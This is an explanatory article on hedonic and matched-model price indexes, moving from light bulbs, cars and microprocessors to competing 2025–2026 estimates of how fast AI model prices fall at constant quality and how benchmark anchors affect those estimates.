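| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Suppose a household replaced its 1990 filament bulbs with the fluorescent bulbs of 1992, and electricity cost the same in both years. Each unit of electricity would produce 4.8 times as much light, so the energy cost of light would fall by 79%. An index that tracks the price of electricity and the price of each kind of bulb would miss this, because it compares each device only with itself, and much of the gain comes when people switch from one device to the next.

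The price of light is unusually easy to adjust for quality because one number describes most of what people want from a lamp. A car or a computer has many qualities, and no physical unit combines them.

### Early hedonic indexes

In 1939 Andrew Court, who worked for the Automobile Manufacturers Association, proposed using market prices to combine a product's features into one measure of quality. He pointed out in *Hedonic Price Indexes with Automotive Examples* that statisticians had designed price indexes for raw materials whose specifications hardly changed. Cars, by contrast, had hundreds of parts and improved rapidly.

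Court used regression to relate the prices of cars to their length, weight, horsepower and year of sale. According to Goodman, who later re-examined the work, each extra horsepower in 1920–1925 was associated with a 0.8% higher price. A car with the same length, weight and power became 12.4% cheaper each year. By 1939 such a car cost 24% of its 1920 price, or 35% after correcting for the general fall in prices.

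Zvi Griliches revived the method in 1961 in a study for a US government committee on price statistics. Triplett, in *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*, credits that study with starting modern research on hedonic indexes, although Griliches, in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, said nothing in it was particularly original. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using the method to adjust computer prices in 1998 and extended it to televisions, refrigerators and washing machines within two years.

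### Three answers from five prices

Three common methods can give three different answers even with very simple data. Suppose that a shop sells two models in month 0 and adds a third in month 1:

| Model | Quality | Price in month 0 | Price in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | $4 |

Buyers with $4 can now get quality 2 instead of quality 1, so something has improved.

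A matched-model index tracks the price of each unchanged product. A and B cost the same as before, so the index shows no change. It leaves out C because C has no price in month 0. In month 2 the index will include C, but only by comparing its price with its month 1 price. If C stays at $4, the index will never record that C was a bargain when it arrived.

Adding a second $4 model to a range with one $2 model and one $4 model raises the average price, even though no model has become more expensive. The geometric mean rises 12%, from √(2 × 4) = $2.83 in month 0 to ∛(2 × 4 × 4) = $3.17 in month 1. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in notebook computers, whose average price rose because buyers moved to better models.

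A hedonic index comes from a regression that explains price by quality:

log₂ p = a + b × quality + d × month

Here log₂ is the base-2 logarithm, which rises by one when a price doubles, and month is 0 or 1. The slope b measures how much the price rises with quality, and d measures how much the price changes between the two months at constant quality.

The slope comes from comparing models within the same month. In month 0 the price doubles with one extra unit of quality, so the slope is 1. In month 1 it doubles over two units, and the best-fitting slope is 0.5. Fitting both months together gives b = 0.6, which is closer to month 1's slope because that month has more models over a wider range.

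Average quality rises from 0.5 to 1 between the months. With a slope of 0.6, this should raise the average log price by 0.3, but it rises by only 0.167. The difference is d = −0.133, and 2 to the power of −0.133 is 0.912, so the price at constant quality falls by about 9%. The regression therefore splits the 12% rise in the average price into a 23% rise due to better quality and a 9% fall in the price of a given quality.

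The 9% figure depends on using the same slope for both months. If each month has its own line, the line for month 0 implies a price of $8 for quality 2, twice what C costs. Prices then fall by an average of 21% across the three models on sale in month 1, but by only 6% across the two on sale in month 0. Real studies have many more models, which makes the slopes more certain, but researchers still have to choose which models' quality to hold constant.

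### Weights and chaining

The example counts every model equally, even if nobody buys it. Official indexes usually give more weight to products on which people spend more. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, describe the standard formulas. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the products people bought in the first period, and a Paasche index compares the cost of those they bought in the last. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

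Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Suppose two products each account for half of spending. One then halves in price, and buyers switch to it until it accounts for 80% of spending. The Laspeyres index, which uses the mix of purchases from before the switch, falls by 25%. The Paasche index, which uses the mix from after the switch, falls by 44%. The Fisher index falls by about 35%.

Weighting by spending would not change the matched-model result for A, B and C, since any weighted average of two unchanged prices is unchanged, but it matters a lot for the hedonic regression. Suppose that A and B each took half of spending in month 0 and equally split whatever C did not take in month 1. A weighted regression would show a fall of 22% if C took 80% of spending in month 1, and a fall of 5% if C took 10%.

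Statisticians often chain an index, calculating the change from each month to the next and multiplying the results. They do this because adjacent months share more products than distant ones. In the BLS's sample of personal computers in the late 1990s, about 85% of machines were still on sale in identical form a month later. At that rate, only about 15% would remain after a year.

Chaining can also accumulate errors. Suppose one product drops from $4 to $2 for a month and then returns to $4, while another stays at $4. An index that averages the price ratios falls by 25% and then rises by 50%, so it ends 12.5% higher (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125) although both prices are back where they started. Economists call this chain drift. Better formulas and less frequent chaining reduce it.

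A hedonic index doesn't always fall faster than a matched one. Bajari and colleagues studied Amazon's clothing sales, using neural networks to turn product descriptions and photographs into numerical features that predicted 80–90% of the variation in prices. From 2013 to 2017, their hedonic Fisher index, chained once a year, fell by 0.98% a year, while a matched Fisher index fell by 3.12% a year. Chain drift may explain part of this surprising difference.

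### Computers that disappeared from the shops

For personal computers, the difference was in the opposite direction. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (Pakes, 2003) compared hedonic and matched-model indexes on data for 1995–1999. The hedonic indexes fell by an average of about 16–18% a year, while the matched-model indexes stayed nearly flat.

The reason was that a matched-model index had to drop every computer no longer on sale a year later, and only about 15% of each year's computers remained. Computers usually disappeared because better ones had made them unattractive at their old prices, so the index left out the machines whose value had fallen most. This selection problem was worst in 1998, when Intel's Pentium II chip displaced 92% of the older machines. Many of the computers still on sale already had that chip, and their prices had risen. Pakes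 avoided the problem by using the new year's regression to estimate what each discontinued computer would have cost if it had still been on sale.

### Chips whose prices stopped falling

A matched-model index can also fail when the old models stay on sale. The official US index for microprocessors, the main chips in computers, fell by almost half each year in the early 2000s but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, as if progress had nearly stopped. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel had mostly stopped lowering the list prices of its older chips. All the desktop chips it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20% of those it introduced in 2010–2012.

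As with model C, a better chip could now enter at an attractive price without affecting the official index. Byrne and colleagues therefore ran hedonic regressions on each pair of adjacent years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (second year)

They measured performance with SPEC scores, an industry benchmark based on how fast a chip completes standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. For comparison, they ran regressions on technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of processor cores and amount of memory on the chip.

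| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic index using benchmark scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic index using technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

In the four years after 2009, the price of a $100 chip would fall to $78 by the official index and to $11 by the index using benchmark scores.

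The regression on characteristics showed almost no improvement in quality because it relied heavily on clock speed, which stopped rising after 2004. Higher clock speeds produced too much heat, so Intel instead put several cores on each chip and improved their design. Benchmark performance kept growing by 29% a year.

The official figure can also be challenged without a regression. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end. Since the new chips were faster, the price of a given level of performance must have fallen by more than that.

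The exact rate is less certain. Intel does not publish the prices its customers actually pay. It may have given growing discounts on older chips without changing their list prices, or buyers may have paid the full list price, in which case few would have bought the older chips. Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures to weight the chips by, so they used only prices from each chip's first year. When they included later prices, the estimated fall for 2009–2013 shrank from 42% to 27% a year.

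They also report that the economist Kenneth Flamm doubted the hidden discounts existed, since the relationship between list and retail prices had not changed after 2006. They reply that deals with large computer makers cannot be inferred from retail prices. The choice between 42% and 27% therefore depends partly on information that only Intel has, but both rates are far from 6%.

### Two ways to read a price schedule

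A hedonic regression fits a line, called a schedule, that shows the market price at each level of quality. The line usually moves over time. Statisticians can describe this movement as the fall in price at a fixed quality or as the rise in quality at a fixed price.

In the example with A, B and C, the log price at any given quality falls by 0.133, equivalent to the 9% fall in price. Dividing 0.133 by the slope of 0.6 gives the gain in quality at a fixed price, which is 0.22 units. On the fitted lines, $4 bought a quality of 1.33 in month 0 and 1.56 in month 1.

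The two descriptions can leave very different impressions. In the regression for 2010 and 2011 by Byrne and colleagues, d was −1.027 and b was 2.59, so the price of a given level of performance fell by 64%, while the performance available for a given price rose by 49%. The price figure is larger because chip prices rose steeply with performance, and a chip 10% faster cost about 28% more. When better products cost much more, a modest improvement in quality makes last year's quality much cheaper.

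How buyers gain depends on what they keep fixed. A company that needs a certain level of performance can spend less, and one with a fixed budget can get more done. Someone who pays the same monthly fee for a chatbot and sends it the same easy requests gets neither benefit.

The schedule also does not show what quality is worth to each buyer. *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) describes a market in which every buyer has a curve showing the most they would pay for each level of quality, and every seller has a curve showing the least they would accept. Deals happen where a buyer's curve just touches a seller's, and the schedule runs through these points. It would reveal sellers' costs if those were all the same, or what quality was worth to buyers if they all had the same tastes and incomes. Normally both groups vary, so the schedule reveals neither the sellers' costs nor the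 value buyers place on quality.

For example, suppose a fast laptop costs $500 more than a slow one. The speed is worth at least $500 to people who bought the fast laptop and at most $500 to people who considered it but chose the slow one. It might be worth $2,000 to an engineer and nothing to someone who only writes letters.

### What a hedonic index says about the cost of living

Although the schedule does not show what buyers would pay, Pakes uses it to set a limit on how much the cost of living has changed. Suppose someone bought a computer for $2,000 last year, and the new schedule prices the same computer at $1,660. If we took $340 away from this person, they could still buy the same computer and have as much left for everything else as before. They may prefer one of the new models, in which case they would be better off than last year even without the $340. Their cost of living has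 therefore fallen by at least $340.

The index thus gives an upper limit on the money people need to stay as well off as before, and the true figure may be much lower. For example, anyone who bought model B for $4 can get model C for the same price in month 1, so they have clearly gained. An index that only prices last month's purchases leaves out this gain, because A and B still cost the same.

The argument holds only if the old product, or something close to it, remains available. It can fail when a company withdraws a product that some people still prefer and nothing similar replaces it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for example, a more capable successor did not compensate users who had liked the older model's manner.

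Pakes also warns against fitting one slope to several years, as the worked example does. The market value of each feature changes when new products arrive, and tests on the computer data strongly rejected a constant slope. An index with constant slopes had a similar long-run average but smoothed out the differences between years, missing part of the sharp fall in 1998. Such an index is also not guaranteed to set an upper limit. As a compromise, the adjacent-year regressions for microprocessors use a separate slope for each overlapping pair of years (2000–2001, then 2001–2002 and so on), which allows for some change without requiring a large sample for each year.

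### Products with no earlier price

None of these methods works well for something entirely new. Before mobile phones existed, there was no price for making a call while walking down the street. The BLS didn't add mobile phones to the consumer price index until 1998, fifteen years after they went on sale. By then the US had about 55 million of them. Hausman notes in *New Products and Price Indices* that adding them had no effect on the index at first, because their price had not changed since the previous month.

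Hausman estimates that the BLS missed about half of the fall in cell phone prices by waiting fifteen years to add the phones to the consumer price index, and would have missed about a quarter by waiting five. But even an index that included cell phones from the day they went on sale would have left out the benefit of being able to buy one at all.

Hausman's solution is to give the product a price for the time before it existed. This "virtual price" is the one at which nobody would have bought it, so for consumers it is equivalent to the product not being for sale. The launch then counts as a fall from the virtual price to the actual one. For Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal launched in 1989, Hausman put the virtual price at about twice the actual price. Adding mobile phones to the price index for US telephone services in 1988–1997 changed an official rise of 1.1% a year to a fall of about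 0.8% a year.

Nobody observes a virtual price, so researchers have to estimate it by extending the demand curve from the prices shops charge to the price at which sales would be zero. Two curves can fit the same sales data equally well but reach zero at very different prices, so estimates of the benefit can differ greatly.

A better version of an existing product can raise the same problem. The pooled regression estimates the price of quality 2 in month 0 at $5.28, and the line for month 0 alone estimates it at $8, but nobody could have bought quality 2 that month. If C can do jobs that A and B could not do at all, its arrival resembles that of the mobile phone, and a line through the prices of inferior models is a poor guide to its value.

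### Can the adjustment overstate quality?

Price indexes miss improvements when new goods appear, but critics say hedonic indexes also count improvements that buyers hardly value. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, notes that the US index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. That figure is for a computer with 2005 specifications, which few people in 2018 would have wanted. The blog argues that extra speed may be worth a lot up to a point and much less beyond it, so measured quality can grow far faster than its value to users.

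Hedonic regression partly protects against this because it values quality by what people pay for it. If nobody cared about speed, fast computers would sell for the same price as slow ones, so the slope b would be zero and the regression would make no adjustment for speed. Dividing price by a benchmark score offers no such protection, because it counts a doubled score as doubled value whatever buyers think.

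The protection is incomplete because the premium for the best models reflects the people who buy them. Someone who needs only quality 0 still pays $2 for model A in month 1 and has gained nothing, even though the hedonic index shows a 9% fall. Buyers may also pay for capacity they can't yet use, such as a computer fast enough for future programs. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* argues that conventional hedonic methods may well overstate the fall in price if the aim is to measure how useful new machines are with current software.

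The same study cites economists who worry about the opposite error. If computers improve in ways the data do not record, such as becoming quieter or more reliable, the regression counts what people pay for these improvements as a higher price for the same quality. The index then falls too slowly, as it did when the data on microprocessors recorded clock speed but not performance.

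## How fast is AI getting cheaper at constant quality?

Published estimates of the annual price decline run from about 40% to more than 99%. Nearly all concern what companies pay to use a model from their own software. The estimates differ so much mainly because researchers priced different things. Some followed every model on sale, while others followed only the cheapest one that reached a certain score. Some priced tokens, and others finished tasks.

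### A hedonic index of listed prices

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied hedonic regression to models that handle text and code. Zhu collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived copies of pricing pages, and estimated a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate. Zhu fitted the regression to overlapping 13-month windows so that the extra price of a more capable model could change over time.

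The hedonic price index fell 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%; 0.51 a year in natural logarithms). A matched-model index fell only 7% a year. The hedonic estimate ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scale and which benchmarks anchored the scale.

The price of AI at constant quality fell by 40% a year, entirely because models got better. The average listed price rose by 7% a year, but the average model on sale also became much more capable. At the market's going rate for capability, that improvement should have raised prices by 79% a year. Dividing 1.07 by 1.79 gives 0.60, which is a 40% fall.

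The index fell mostly in months when new models entered the data, and February and September 2025 account for half of the total change. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, smaller and cheaper versions of GPT-5, produced most of the September drop. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini produced most of a smaller drop in May. In February, May and September, models already on sale moved the log index by 0.002 at most. The matched-model index, which tracks only models already on sale, therefore missed nearly all of the decline in those months.

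The index fell by 56% between January and December 2025. From January to July 2026 it rose by about 5%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The 40% rate therefore averages a steep fall and a standstill, and it depends on the dates chosen. It falls to 35% if the period starts one month later, after the February step.

Such an index can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 52% a year because it included August 2026, when Zhu had to take prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Almost every listing in the data changed between July and August, which looked like a large price cut, but the median price change among the 203 models with prices in both months was zero. Zhu now ends the main index in July.

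Zhu's prices are also list prices. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and nobody outside the companies knows whether those discounts have grown.

### The price of a finished task

A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because reasoning models can use many more tokens to complete it. Zhu therefore multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of this index rose 36% a year, another rose 120% and a third fell 38%, but each result was compatible with no change.

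The main problem was that Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token count, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The result is therefore weak evidence either way.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, had better data for this purpose. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark at different times between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price per token available at the time. They estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell, focusing on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

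The price of a given result fell about 5-fold a year on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

### The cheapest model in each tier

Measured prices fall much faster when only the cheapest models are tracked. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. The data give the lowest price in each tier of benchmark performance. The paper combines the tiers in a chained Fisher index, adding each new tier the month after it first appeared.

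By this index, the price per token fell 35-fold a year, or 97%. But models' answers to benchmark questions also got about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell about 16-fold a year (35 divided by 2.2), or 94%.

Korinek and McKelvey used the 94% figure to estimate how much AI the United States produces. From electricity use and chip rental prices, they calculated that spending on AI computing power rose by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. They assumed that half of the computing power went to inference (running finished models for users) and half to training and research. Inference spending therefore grew 2.4-fold while its price fell to one-sixteenth, which means its quality-adjusted output grew about 39-fold. They estimated that training and research output grew by 788%, and averaged the two growth rates to get 2,271% for AI output as a whole.

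That average gives inference half the weight, in line with its share of spending, but it is a simple average of two very different growth rates. A Fisher quantity index with the same shares would give about 1,750%. The price index is a larger source of uncertainty than the averaging method.

### The estimates in one unit

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data to build a hedonic index that gives more weight to heavily used models and holds capability, speed and a few other features constant.

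Zhu also summarises three earlier studies. Cottier and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each of several scores, and found that these prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The OECD built a price index covering several kinds of AI model, which fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

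An f-fold fall equals a percentage fall of 1 − 1/f, so a 13-fold fall is a 92% fall. The OECD's 80% fall took 22 months, which is equivalent to 58% a year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year | Gain per dollar after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | All listings, per token | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 7% | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listings with a capability estimate, per token | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 40% | 1.7-fold |
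| OECD | Several kinds of AI model | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 58% | 2.4-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | OpenRouter models weighted by use, per token | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | 71% | 3.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per benchmark run | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 79–91% | 5- to 12-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to complete tasks | Since 2023 | 92% | 13-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey, adjusted for length | Cheapest model in each tier | 2023–2025 | 94% | 16-fold |
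| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, per token | 2023–2025 | 97% | 35-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | Cheapest model above each score, per token | From Apr 2023 | 89–99.9% | 9- to 900-fold |

Percentages understate the difference between the fastest estimates. After a year, a fixed budget buys 13 times as much if prices fall by 92% and 35 times as much if they fall by 97%.

### Why the estimates differ

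The measured rate of price decline depends heavily on which level of performance researchers hold constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Prices seem to drop fastest soon after a model first reaches a new level, probably because rivals then offer the same performance for less. Korinek and McKelvey keep adding new tiers at about that stage, which may be one reason their index falls so quickly.

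Tracking only the cheapest models also tends to show a faster fall in price. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models instead of only the best-value ones, the yearly price fall shrank from 12-fold to 7-fold in mathematics and from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold in science.

This cannot explain the whole gap between 40% and 97%. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, the median and the 75th percentile as of January 2025. Those prices fell by 37% and 57% a year, not far from the 40% for all listings.

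The choice of years may explain more. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices fell unusually fast in 2023, when the market was new, and their data start later. When GPT-4 launched in March 2023, it had few rivals and cost $45 per million tokens, the average of its input and output prices. But a longer period doesn't always give a faster fall. When Zhu fitted one regression to all the data from February 2024 onwards, the estimated fall was only 21–23% a year, and the margin of error included zero.

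Weighting probably explains much of the difference between the two hedonic indexes. Zhu counts an obscure model as much as a popular one, while Zhang and colleagues give more weight to models that process more tokens. In a check on 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's price index fell by 86% a year with equal weights and 95% when weighted by use. The check is small, and even the equal-weight decline is far above 40%, so the choice of models mattered too.

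Weighting also changes the matched-model result. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the prices of continuing models fell by 14% a year when all models counted equally, but rose by about 11% when weighted by use. The rise came from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers raised low introductory prices after the models became popular.

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output depends heavily on how fast prices fell. They estimate that the output of inference grew by 3,750% in 2025. If we keep their spending figures and their correction for longer answers, but use the 71% price fall found by Zhang and colleagues, output would have grown by about 280%. With Zhu's 40% fall, it would have grown by about 80%. Korinek and McKelvey write that AI output has grown extraordinarily fast under any reasonable assumptions. Growth is fast in all three cases, but the highest rate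 is more than 40 times the lowest.

### What statistical agencies do now

Official US price indexes do not adjust for improvements in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices with matched models rather than hedonic regression. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, has used the same software index in its PCE measure of consumer prices.

In a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain why matched-model indexes worked better in the past. Software companies used to sell a new version every few years and discount the old one. The discount showed roughly what the new features were worth, so the index picked up some of the improvement. Many companies now sell subscriptions and update the product continuously, so there is no old version to discount. If a company adds an AI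 assistant to a $20 subscription and raises the price to $25, a matched-model index can show 25% inflation even if the product has improved by more than that.

The problem became more pressing in November 2025, when the official software price index began to rise sharply after falling for about 25 years. Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026) reports a record increase of 14.5% in the year to May 2026. Some of the increase came from flash drives, which the index also covers, because demand from AI data centres had made memory chips expensive. Barbarino and colleagues found that the prices of the best-selling flash drives online had risen by 69% since November.

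Barbarino and colleagues then tried adjusting the rest for quality. They compared recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their predecessors on a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% between November 2025 and March 2026. Since most consumer software does not improve as fast as the best AI models, they assumed that only a quarter or a half of this gain reached consumers.

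| Share of the AI gain that reaches consumer software | Yearly change in software prices |
|---|---|
| None | +74% |
| One quarter | +31% |
| One half | +2% |
| All | −36% |

The figures are four-month changes converted to yearly rates, and the last row extends the paper's calculation. The paper calls the benchmark gains a likely upper limit, so it did not propose the last row as realistic. Nobody has measured what share of those gains reaches consumers, and whether software prices were rising sharply or falling depends on the share assumed.

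The 39.4% is an average of relative increases in benchmark scores, which is not really an amount of quality either. A model whose score rises from 10% to 20% counts as improving by 100%, while one whose score rises from 80% to 90% counts as improving by only 12.5%, although it now fails half as often. A different mix of easy and hard benchmarks could therefore produce a very different average for the same models.

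BEA's response so far concerns the mix of products. *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that BEA would replace the consumer software index with a combination of three indexes, which also cover video games and hosting services. The change was due from 30 September 2026, and the announcement mentions no quality adjustment for AI. Zhu notes that researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested hedonic regressions for cloud computing in 2023 but presented them as exploratory.

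### Proposals for official indexes

Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal that Zhu credits to Makridis and Brynjolfsson, recommends that the agencies publish experimental software indexes adjusted for quality. It suggests using benchmark scores, reliability measures or user satisfaction ratings. Without a correction for rising expectations, like the one for Chatbot Arena's votes, an index based on satisfaction ratings could show no change in quality while the models improved.

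The same proposal recommends an index of how intensively each industry uses AI, based on token counts that developers would report in a standard unit. The index would be much more timely than surveys. But it would measure use, not quality, and it would rise if models started writing longer answers to the same questions, even if nobody was using AI for anything new.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, proposes different ways to measure prices for different kinds of software. Existing indexes would continue to cover traditional programs. For AI features in office software, statisticians could compare the prices of the same subscription with and without them. For AI agents that charge by the job, the index would track the cost of a completed task, adjusted for how many tasks the agent can complete.

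One way to adjust the price of frontier models for quality is to divide the price per token by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a trial with 19 model releases from March 2023 to March 2026, the unadjusted price per token fell by 24.5% a year and the adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year.

Dividing a price by an ECI score is a mistake because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, so at the same price GPT-5 would appear 16% cheaper per point. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, which would not change the index's predictions, GPT-5 would appear 48% cheaper. Hedonic regression avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between scores.

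The trial's result is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's published scores. The gap between the two trends implies that scores rose by about 85% in three years, but even Claude Fable 5.2, released eight months after the end of the trial's data, scores only 38% higher than GPT-4.

### Better models or lower prices

A price index can fall without the best models improving. The drops in Zhu's index came largely from small models such as GPT-5 nano, which made good performance cheaper but did not extend what AI could do. In early 2026, by contrast, the index did not fall even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was more than twice its predecessor's, and then Fable 5.

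These facts are compatible because the index compares each new model's price with the existing market price for its level of capability. In Zhu's main estimate, a model that is one standard deviation more capable typically costs 75% more. If a company releases such a model at that higher price, the index does not change.

The regression can also be used to estimate how much the capability available at a fixed price rose, which is closer to a measure of capability progress. Dividing the yearly fall in the log price, 0.51, by the typical slope, 0.56, gives a rise of about 0.9 standard deviations a year. The same calculation gives between 0.8 and 0.9 for all six versions of Zhu's index, each on its own scale, even though their price falls range from 29% to 59%. The price falls differ mainly because the versions give different estimates of how much more buyers paid for better models.

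Gundlach and colleagues also estimated progress at a fixed cost. The odds of answering a science question correctly rose 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only 2-fold among models that cost the same to run. Measured in log-odds, about half of the progress on these questions was therefore associated with higher spending, compared with only about 15% in mathematics.

People who always want the best model have been paying more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Over the same period, older levels of performance became cheap, so a company that needs only last year's quality can see its costs fall while one that needs the best available model sees them rise.

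Prices have also fallen partly for reasons other than better models. Chips have become cheaper for the same performance, and competition can force developers to accept lower profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which any company can host, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score in mathematics fell about 5-fold a year for open-weight models and 12-fold for all models. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attribute a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, including better training data. This breakdown is rough because the margins of error for open-weight models and all models overlap widely.

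A fall in the quality-adjusted price also does not show that users gained as much. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. At the growth rate they estimate for 2025, AI output would increase about eightfold in eight months, but the total value that American users said they got from AI rose by about half over the eight months to March 2026.

Buyers' choices may be better evidence that they care about the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale. Its price had usually not changed, but customers had moved to newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

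How quickly a frontier model lost its share of use depended on the task. Its share halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of code, and they may switch because of benchmark results rather than because they notice a difference themselves. Still, we would expect this pattern if older models were already good enough for translation but not for programming.

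## How far can an index built on test scores be trusted?

To pick the best model, you only need a ranking. An index of progress also needs the distances between models, and two scales can agree on the ranking while disagreeing about those. Suppose four models go on sale over two years, and two teams of testers measure their capability:

| Model | On sale | Price | Capability, first team | Capability, second team |
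|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Year 1 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Year 2 | $1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Year 2 | $2 | 4 | 5 |

Both teams rank the models in the same order, and both find that average capability rose by 3 units. On the first team's scale, the price doubles with each unit of capability, so 3 more units should have made models eight times as expensive. The average price did not change, so the price at constant quality fell by 87.5%. On the second team's scale, the price doubles every two units, so the same increase should have made models 2.8 times as expensive, and the price at constant quality fell by 65%.

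### Zhu's audit of the anchor benchmarks

Zhu checked whether the hedonic index that fell 40% a year has this weakness. Its capability scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks, which link models from before and after July 2024. An anchor can do this only if equally capable models get equal scores on it, whenever they came out. Zhu tested this by adding a term to the usual formula:

logit(score) = a × (capability − difficulty − γ × newer)

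Here a is the benchmark's slope, and "newer" is 1 for models from later years and 0 for the rest. If γ is zero, the benchmark works the same way for both groups. Zhu also accounted for scores flattening near the maximum, which could otherwise look like a difference between old and new models.

Six of the nine anchors with enough data for this test behaved differently for newer models: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, a set of school science questions. Contamination could produce this pattern, because newer models have had more opportunity to train on old questions. Uneven progress could also produce it. If recent models improved more in mathematics than in general knowledge, a knowledge test would behave differently for them even if no questions had leaked.

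Zhu had planned to rely mainly on another test, which compares models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Seven of the anchors are older than nearly all the models, so Zhu could run this test on only three. All three failed, including two that had passed the comparison by year. MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, was the only anchor to pass every test Zhu could run on it.

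Comparing models by release date may not show whether contamination is the cause. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 69 other models. The only models too old to have been trained on the benchmarks were a few weak ones, which had little in common with the rest. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how the questions were averaged. Zhu's results are therefore good evidence that six anchors work differently for newer models, but weak evidence that contamination is the reason.

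### What happened without the six anchors

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six anchors. The ranking of the 496 models compared hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the estimated fall in prices changed much more. The table gives yearly price falls in natural logarithms, with percentages in brackets. The slope is the rise in log price for each standard deviation of capability.

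| Treatment of measurement error | Fall, all ten anchors | Fall, six removed | Slope, all ten anchors | Slope, six removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (pre-specified) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The method Zhu chose in advance gives a reduction of 0.17, which could be chance (interval −0.32 to 0.67). The other two methods give reductions of 0.40 and 0.51, both well outside the margin of error.

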